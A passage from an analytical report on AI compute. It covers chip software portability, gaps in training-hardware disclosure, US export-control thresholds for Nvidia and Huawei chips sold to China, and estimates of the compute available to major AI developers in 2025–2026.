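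SpaceX can also end either contract with 90 days' notice, although Google's is protected until the end of 2026. A developer that started an eight-month training run could therefore lose its chips before the run finished. This risk matters less for serving Gemini, because Google can move users to other chips as they become available.

### Software as a limit on access

A developer may be able to afford a chip but lack the code to use it well. Models written in PyTorch need the chip maker's own software to run, such as Nvidia's CUDA or Amazon's Neuron for Trainium. Google built its TPU software mainly around JAX. A model's high-level code can often move between chips with modest changes, but programmers have to rewrite many of the low-level routines that make it fast.

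Google has tried several ways to make TPUs easier for PyTorch users. One tool, TorchAX, translates each PyTorch operation into JAX operations, which the TPU then runs. SemiAnalysis reports that these extra layers caused many problems. Google's newer project, TorchTPU, makes the TPU a standard PyTorch device, much like a GPU. Developers can run their code one operation at a time to find mistakes, then compile it for speed. TorchTPU also supports PyTorch's usual tools for splitting a training job across many chips. It was still in private beta in early September 2026, and Google planned to release the code around mid-October.

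TorchTPU removes a translation step, but it doesn't make every model run well on a TPU. Ironwood's matrix circuits suit attention heads with a width of 256, as the Olmo 3 run showed. At a width of 64, as in OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, the main attention multiplications can use at most a quarter of those circuits. Nvidia's GPUs work on smaller blocks of numbers and lose almost nothing at that width. SemiAnalysis estimates that a model with suitable dimensions takes weeks to adapt for serving on TPUs, while one with unsuitable dimensions first needs new low-level routines.

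Whether the move is worth the effort depends on the size of the developer's budget:

Break-even computing budget = cost of moving the code ÷ share of the budget saved

Suppose moving to a new chip takes ten engineers six months, and each engineer costs $500,000 a year. The move then costs $2.5 million. If the new chip cuts computing costs by 20%, the developer must spend more than $12.5 million on computing to save more than the move cost. A small laboratory with $5 million to spend would save only $1 million, so it would lose money by switching. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Even if its move cost 100 times as much, a 20% saving would recover the cost in about three weeks. Large developers can therefore switch between chipmakers far more easily than small ones.

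The developer also has to test the model again, because different chips may add numbers in a different order and round the results differently. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found accuracy differences of up to 9%, partly due to the hardware. It also cites an extreme case in which the GLM-4.6 model's score on a science test ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company served it. Hardware alone is unlikely to explain that range, because a score near zero suggests a faulty setup rather than a rounding problem.

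### Which chips trained which models?

Developers rarely say which chips they used. Ríos and colleagues looked for evidence of the hardware used to train the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's description, research paper and code for signs such as the name of a chip or a chip maker's programming tools. When the signs were weak, they used a language model to make the final judgment.

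A search for the chips used for 3,876 models found signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of them, or 41%. For more than 40% of the models, it found no usable sign of any chip. Nvidia therefore appeared in at least two-thirds of the models whose chips could be identified. Few developers other than Google disclosed training on TPUs, and among the well-known laboratories, only China's Zhipu AI disclosed using Huawei's Ascend.

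The survey is better evidence of poor disclosure than of Nvidia's market share. It counts a small model trained in an afternoon the same as one trained on thousands of chips. It also treats a reference to CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware, but PyTorch code often mentions CUDA even when the model was trained on other hardware.

Developers of closed models are no better at disclosing which chips they used. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of them, and some of those entries come from sources other than the developer. Developers can also train a single model on more than one maker's chips, as Amazon did for Nova Pro with Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's filings show that it pays for Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, but the company does not say which of them it used to train a particular Claude model.

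## How do export controls use chip comparisons to limit access?

US export controls set a legal threshold for chips, and a company needs a license to sell China any chip that scores above it. The choice of what to measure has mattered as much as the level of the threshold. After the first rule limited the speed of links between chips, Nvidia sold China a chip with slow links and full arithmetic speed. After the second rule limited arithmetic speed, Nvidia sold a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory. In 2026 the US government added limits based on memory bandwidth and on the computing power that a data center provides to Chinese companies.

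### From link speed to performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export rules, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. Its speed multiplied by its bit width had to be at least 4,800. It also had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with chips other than memory (ArentFox, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The bureau reviewed most applications under a *presumption of denial*, meaning it normally refused them.

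These limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100. A chip reaches the 4,800 threshold if it performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The A100 performs 624 trillion and 312 trillion, 4% above the threshold, and its NVLink connections run at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second.

The 2022 rule also restricted exports for supercomputers in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100,000 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200,000 trillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so this definition is a poor measure of a cluster's value for AI.

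In October 2023 the bureau kept the speed threshold and dropped the one for links, as the National Law Review explains. It also added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters

TPP is the chip's speed multiplied by bit width, and the area includes only dies with modern three-dimensional transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the thresholds in full:

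| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Density matters because a buyer can connect many small chips. A chip with a quarter of an H100's silicon and a quarter of its speed would have a TPP of 3,958, below the main threshold. The rule would still cover it because its density would be the same as the H100's, about 19. Export Compliance Daily reports that the bureau wanted to control chips below the 2022 limits that were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications."

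According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the change brought many more products under control, including some powerful gaming chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the presumption that license applications for exports to China will be denied. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800.

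### The A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia made three main chips for China under these rules. The table compares them with the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere. Densities assume a die of 826 square millimeters for the A100 and A800 and 814 for the others.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | NVLink, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,039 |
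| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

The A800 and H800 complied with the 2022 rule only because they had slower links. The H800 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as the H100, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. That is more than three times the speed threshold, but the chip did not need a license because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the speed and link limits.

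Slower links reduce performance by less than the gap in specified link speeds. When Llama 3.1 405B is split across eight chips, exchanging results takes about 1.1 microseconds per token per layer on H800s and 0.5 on H100s. The arithmetic takes at least 2.4 microseconds, so even if the chips could not compute during the exchange, the H800s would be only about a sixth slower.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Because of the limit on link speed, its engineers had to work hard to reduce communication between chips, but the model was still close to the best of its time.

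The 2023 rule ended sales of both chips, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

H20 TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

The total processing performance (TPP) of Nvidia's H20 is 1.3% below the 2,400 at which the first lower-tier limit starts. The second limit starts at a TPP of 1,600 but applies only to chips with a performance density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. Nvidia stayed below these thresholds by using a large die and leaving much of its arithmetic capacity switched off.

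The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, so a developer needs 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s to train at the same speed with the same MFU. Matching Meta's 16,000 H100s would take about 107,000 H20s, which would need a larger network and fail more often. The H20 might reach a higher MFU because its memory can easily supply data as fast as the chip can process it, but the increase could not make up for the much lower TPP.

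For inference, the H20 can beat the H100 because it reads its memory 19% faster. At 8 bits, each weight takes up one byte and needs two operations per user. The H20 therefore stays ahead until about 44 users share each reading of the weights:

296 trillion ÷ (2 × 3.35 trillion) = 44

When an H20 serves more users at once, its slow arithmetic limits its speed. Long conversations favor it again because they require more reading from memory. An H20 can therefore be a weak chip for pretraining but a good one for running agents or generating text in reinforcement learning.

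The US government stopped H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

### The H200 and the rules of 2026

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. The bureau now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit addresses a gap in the 2023 thresholds, which did not account for the H20's high memory bandwidth.

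The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the arithmetic limit. Nvidia's GB200, at 40,000, is far over it.

The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- US customers must not face delays because of the sales, and the exports must not divert factory capacity from them.
- Total exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received since its launch.
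- The buyer must screen its users and keep out military ones.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

The cap depends on past US sales of the same chip. For example, if US customers had received a million H200s, China could receive up to 500,000, which have the same total rated speed as 500,000 H100s.

The testing requirement brings the chips into the United States, where the government can tax them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a new tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the license policy.

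Few Nvidia H200s reached China at first. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). China was also restricting imports. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August under Chinese import licenses, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

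Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200-generation products to China in its third quarter, about 2% of its data center revenue. That would buy about 92,000 chips at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, and probably fewer at the H200's price. On November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China and had left such sales out of its forecast, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

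Two days later, a new rule extended the controls from chips to computing services. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million across all linked sites. Data centers that already provide this much must obtain a license by mid-February 2027.

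That threshold corresponds to about 758 H100s, 300 GB200s or 86 Rubins. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800-hours to train V3, so 758 chips of the same speed would need about five months to repeat the run. The limit is far below the size of a frontier cluster and low enough to affect serious training.

The limit's effect depends on the number format used for training. TPP counts the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, so a data center reaches the limit with 200 GB300s, which have the 8-bit speed of about 506 H100s. A company that trains at 8 bits can therefore use a third less computing power on GB300s than on GB200s before the license requirement applies.

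Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt, which could matter a lot to social media companies. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. It formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing plan that the government never enforced.

### Huawei against Nvidia: chip, system and supply

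Export controls limit what China can buy, so their effect depends on what Chinese companies can make. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with 2,500 trillion for Nvidia's GB200. Epoch AI likewise estimates that Nvidia's B200 has about 3 times the performance of the 910C. In 2018, the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips was more than 10 times.

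Huawei leads when comparing whole systems. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 of the chips, more than five times as many as the 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. It performs about 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 1.7 times as many as the Nvidia rack, and has 3.6 times as much memory. But SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia rack, so the Nvidia rack does 2.3 times as much computing with the same electricity.

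*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online analysis, considered Huawei ahead of AMD in building large systems of this kind. It also noted that outsiders did not know how reliable the system was, and that China could not yet produce it without foreign parts.

Nvidia's newer hardware has since removed Huawei's lead. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 chips almost equals the CloudMatrix 384 at 16 bits. At 8 bits it is about twice as fast, assuming the 910C runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap rated its next chip, the Ascend 950, at 1,000 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second, while one Rubin chip performs 17.5 times as many.

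Nvidia and Huawei both need HBM for their AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Nvidia also gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total supply of computing power would be about 200 times Huawei's.

| Comparison | Nvidia's result divided by Huawei's |
|---|---|
| One GB200 and one Ascend 910C, 16-bit speed | 3.2 |
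| GB200 NVL72 and CloudMatrix 384, 16-bit speed | 0.6 |
| The same systems, speed per kilowatt | 2.3 |
| Computing power from each company's 2026 memory supply | About 200 |
| Computing power from each company's 2028 memory supply | About 100 |

The last row is a projection. Chinese factories should make much more HBM by 2028, which would narrow the memory gap to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would grow to 9 times. Even if Huawei also obtained ten times its domestic memory supply from abroad, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia that year. Huawei hopes to make up for its older manufacturing technology by stacking circuits vertically, but it does not expect the first Ascend chip with this design until 2030.

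Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 18% of the power of xAI's Colossus 2 but only about 7% of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the rated speed of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 has about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). At the GB200's usual efficiency, that much power would support the equivalent of about 1.14 million H100s.

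Huawei's Horinger site should reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028. The largest data centers are growing much faster. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest one had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continued from Colossus 2's present size, the largest data center would have about 5 million H100e by early 2028, and Horinger would have less than 3% of that capacity.

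National totals of AI computing power are less lopsided than chip production. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. This is smaller than Huawei's 200-fold gap, probably mostly because Chinese companies have also bought chips from Nvidia and from Chinese makers other than Huawei. A country's share of chips also differs from the computing power its developers can use, since they may rent some abroad. The November 2026 rule is an attempt to control what developers can use.

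### Has anyone trained a frontier model on Ascend chips?

Evidence from 2026 shows large training runs on Chinese chips, but none yet at the scale of the leading American developers' runs. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on April 24 and said it had optimized the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support V4. Neither statement shows which chips trained V4, because a developer can train a model on Nvidia hardware and then adapt it to run on Huawei's. Cunningham writes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Reuters later reported some use of Ascend chips.

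Zhipu AI has disclosed training on Ascend chips, but Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, is a clearer example of large-scale training on Chinese hardware. It reported training a model with one trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If each were as fast as an Ascend 910C, the cluster would perform 39 million trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is more than twice the rated speed of the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the cluster was large enough to train a capable model. But it is only a seventh of the rated speed of the 110,000 GB200s that xAI had online at Colossus 2 in October 2025.

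The number of weights is not enough evidence either, because the total computation depends on how many of them are active and how much text the developer trains on. A published training record would be better evidence if it included the number of tokens, the number of active weights, the MFU and the time lost to failures.

### Should the United States sell newer chips to China?

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that American companies should compete in China. In April, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country," as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler similarly argued for the January rule in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying controlled H200 sales would strengthen American technology.

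Supporters of H200 sales to China can argue that American developers would keep much better chips, because the H200 has only a ninth of Rubin's TPP. The H200 is also just 27% faster than the Ascend 910C at 16 bits, which suggests that a Chinese customer refused an H200 could buy something fairly close to it. On this view, a ban gives Huawei revenue and encourages programmers to write for its chips, but has little effect on what China can train.

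Opponents of H200 exports to China want to limit the computing power of Chinese laboratories and preserve the American lead, so they compare the H200 with the chips China could otherwise obtain in quantity. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to replace a large volume of imports. The Institute for Progress used this kind of comparison to estimate how much unlimited H200 exports would shrink the American lead.

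A shipment can look trivial or important depending on what it is compared with. The roughly 92,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold to China in its third quarter have about as much total rated 8-bit speed as the Rubin chips it now ships in four days. That is also slightly more than the total for the whole Horinger data center.

The supply figures support the opponents' case, at least for the next two years. Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is memory, so extra customers would not help it make many more chips soon. China's import restrictions also make it less likely that sales would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia, because Beijing is promoting domestic chips whether or not Nvidia's are available. James judged in August that the H200 had arrived too late to win back the market.

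Supporters have a better argument about the longer term. A ban might bring Huawei revenue and experienced programmers sooner, and both could help it once Chinese memory production grows. The strength of this argument depends on how soon Huawei can turn more demand into more chips, and on how much a lead in computing power matters until then.

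## Which developers have enough computing power to train a frontier model?

At the end of 2025, at least five developers had enough computing power to match the largest known training run: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Each could have done it in three months with less than a fifth of its chips. Access to chips explains fairly well which developers can train a frontier model, but it is much less useful for judging whose model is best.

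### From chips to a training run

Four factors determine the size of a run:

Training computation = chips in service × peak speed × MFU × seconds

The peak speed and the MFU must both refer to the training format. For 100,000 H100s that train at 16 bits for 90 days with an MFU of 40%, the result is:

100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At 8 bits and an MFU of 30%, the same chips would perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 50% more. Either run would take 216 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so either run would cost between $324 million and $648 million. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 1.3% as many.

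No developer can put its whole fleet into one training run, because some chips serve customers and many others run experiments. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, but only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for smaller experiments, generating training data, and models it didn't release.

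Suppose a developer has 1.74 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, and uses half of them for research. If it does two consecutive 90-day final runs a year and uses 9.6% of the year's research computing for them, each run can use about 20% of the research chips, or 174,000 H100e. The table starts from this case, with 8-bit training and an MFU of 30%, and changes one assumption at a time.

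| Assumption changed | Size of run, in 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0 |
| Fleet of 1.25 million H100e | 5.8 |
| Fleet of 2.19 million H100e | 10.1 |
| MFU of 20% | 5.4 |
| MFU of 40% | 10.7 |
| 16-bit training with an MFU of 40% | 5.4 |
| Two-thirds of the fleet for research | 10.7 |
| One run a year, with twice the chips or twice the time | 16 |
| All research chips in one run | 40 |
| The whole fleet in one run | 80 |

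The share of its fleet that a developer commits to a training run affects the result more than the size of the fleet does. Using the top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI instead of the bottom multiplies the result by 1.75, while putting every research chip into the run multiplies it by five.

The 20% is also uncertain because 9.6% is a share of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

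Reinforcement learning, however, lowers the estimate. Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 15% to 35% for pretraining but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating text. (Their appendix uses a lower range, 1% to 10%.) If half the chip time went to reinforcement learning at 10% MFU and half to pretraining at 30%, the average would be 20%, and the run would shrink to 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

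### Five developers at the end of 2025

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power each developer can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. The figures below are in millions of H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
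| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.79 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only five developers so far, all American, but Epoch AI believes these five had the most computing power in the world in 2025 and 2026.

**OpenAI** is the only one of the five developers to have disclosed its capacity over time, which it reported in gigawatts of electric power: 0.2 at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert these figures into chips, Epoch AI assumes a 90% chance that they cover only IT power and a 10% chance that they also include cooling and other losses. It also assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay for installation. OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025 works out to 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1.9 gigawatts would power 1.80 million H100e. The full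 model gives 1.74 million, probably because it also includes some older and less efficient A100s.

If the 1.9 gigawatts covered whole buildings, OpenAI would have had only a little over 1 million H100e. Its spending makes that unlikely. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its rate of spending at the end of the year would have paid for about 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time.

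**Anthropic's** figure rests on weaker evidence, because it starts from a rival's estimate. In an April 2026 memo, OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. In the same memo, OpenAI described Anthropic as short of computing power and claimed a structural lead for itself (Quartz, 2026). Epoch AI therefore allows for 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which might suggest a smaller fleet, but Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added many of them late in the year. The best support for a total above 1 million H100e is Amazon's site in Indiana, where about 700,000 Trainium2s provided 470,000 H100e, probably all or nearly all for Anthropic.

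**Meta** owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. Its AI laboratory shares this computing power with the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at 52%, with a range of 33% to 81%, and adds about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. The main uncertainty for Google DeepMind is also how much of its parent's fleet it can use.

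**SpaceXAI** has the narrowest range because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus data centers, which held at least 554,000 H100e. Epoch AI's article introducing the estimates gives a total of 0.62 million, slightly lower than the table's.

### Which rankings are uncertain?

Nobody outside the companies can say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power at the end of 2025. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI was ahead. The same rough calculation gives about a 70% chance that Anthropic was ahead of Meta's lab.

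OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain, even though their intervals overlap. The calculation gives about a 90% chance that OpenAI was ahead, which is probably too low because both companies' power figures come from OpenAI. If one figure covers whole buildings, the other probably does too, and OpenAI would still be ahead. OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money than Anthropic by then. SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

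The ranking may differ for research computing power alone, which matters more for training. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its capacity for research, roughly its share in the first half of 2026, its research capacity was about 0.79 million H100e, compared with about 0.87 million for OpenAI. That is about 10% less than OpenAI, although Anthropic's total computing power was 32% less.

Google DeepMind may have had more computing power than either. Alphabet reported spending $16.8 billion in 2025 under a heading that mostly covers shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, but Google pays much less for each unit of computing power. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that DeepMind used the equivalent of around 1 million H100 chips for research, but weak evidence, because Alphabet's heading also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

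### What changed in 2026

Among developers whose spending on computing is known, Anthropic's has grown fastest, about fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 per H100e-hour, $10 billion a quarter would pay for 2.3 to 4.6 million H100e. The range is wide because Anthropic rents cheap Trainium2s and TPUs but also pays SpaceX a high price for Nvidia GPUs.

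OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, which would put it above 5.2 million H100e by the end of 2026. This projection is based on a spending plan, and late chip deliveries could easily delay some of the new capacity.

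SpaceXAI's position is unusual because its parent, SpaceX, has been renting out its chips. Colossus 1 and 2 had grown to about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026. After the deal with Anthropic, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI. Google's rental of 110,000 GPUs from October would reduce that to about 0.8 million if SpaceX added no capacity before then. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

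There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Meta. Google said in February that just over half of its machine learning capacity would go to its cloud business in 2026, about the same share as in 2025, so DeepMind's computing power has probably grown roughly in line with Google's whole fleet. Meta has signed large cloud contracts, including one with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031, but little of that capacity was running in early 2026.

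### How large are the largest runs?

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how many H100e a developer needs to finish runs of different sizes in 90 days at 8-bit precision and an MFU of 30%. The percentages are shares of each developer's fleet at the end of 2025.

| Size of run, FLOP | H100e needed | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
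|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 108,000 | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 × 10²⁷ | 217,000 | 12% | 18% | 34% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 1,083,000 | 62% | 91% | 171% |

The largest known training run thus came from xAI, which had the smallest of the five fleets. The others may have trained models as large or larger, but outsiders need information to estimate a run, and xAI was open about its data centers.

The largest training run of 2026 probably used several times as much computation as Grok 4's. Epoch AI finds that the training computation of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Extending that trend from Grok 4 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the trend may have changed without anyone outside the companies noticing.

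Estimating the size of a training run from a developer's fleet gives a lower number than the trend does. If OpenAI had about 3 million H100e in the middle of 2026, the assumptions behind the first table would allow a run of 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 2.8 × 10²⁷ if it did only one large run that year. The trend gives roughly two to four times as much. To follow it, OpenAI would have had to commit over a third of its fleet to one model for three months, which is possible but would have left much less computing power for its many customers.

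### Which chips trained the current models?

Knowing which chips a developer has narrows down which ones could have trained its latest model, but doesn't show which ones did. The last column is therefore an inference from each developer's fleet, not a statement by the developer.

| Model | Main chips available to the developer | Likely training chips |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Trainium for at least part |
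| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Mostly Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | TPUs, some Nvidia GPUs | TPUs |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | Nvidia GPUs, some AMD GPUs | Nvidia GPUs |

The entry for Claude is the least certain. In 2026, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads" and said it expected large amounts of Trainium3 later in the year. But Amazon's cloud also includes Nvidia GPUs, and Anthropic may well have trained one model on more than one kind of chip.

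There is a stronger case that GPT-6.2 Astra was trained on Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes that none of OpenAI's non-Nvidia chips had reached a significant scale by the end of 2025, although some may have since. About 80% of the computing capacity Meta owned came from Nvidia chips and the rest from AMD chips, excluding small numbers of Meta's own chips.

The evidence is mixed for the leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek's V4. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models but are only beginning to be used to train them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

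Meituan's trillion-weight model is the clearest exception. If its 50,000 Chinese accelerators were as fast as the Ascend 910C and ran at an MFU of 40% for 90 days, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a quarter of Grok 4's total. At an MFU of 20%, which may be more realistic with immature software, they would perform about an eighth of Grok 4's total.

### Do chips decide who leads?

Five developers use a large share of the world's computing power. The estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100e, which is between 38% and 51% of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide at the end of 2025. Their share may rise quickly. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five, leaving few chips for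 a newcomer to rent.

Developers clearly believe that chips are decisive. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its ability to train frontier models depends on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reports. Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in a prospectus, so this wording is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic's spending commitments are stronger evidence. The company expects $451.6 billion of its purchase and lease obligations to fall due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. But some of that money will pay for serving customers, and a company with a popular product would need chips for that even if it never trained another model.

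Good models can earn a developer the money to buy more chips, so the link between computing power and model quality is hard to interpret. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about 0.21 million H100e, almost the same as xAI and slightly less than Meta's laboratory by the central estimates. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. But Anthropic could afford many of its chips because its models were already good. Its annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in the second quarter it made about two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing.

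Meta's experience shows that a large fleet of chips is not enough. It built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 to train frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000, and Meta never released the model. It then spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and hired heavily from its rivals. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described it as trying to catch up. Meta's laboratory had to share its chips, but the laboratory probably still had about as many as Anthropic at the end of 2024, so sharing does not explain the difference in results.

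#### Strong models from smaller budgets

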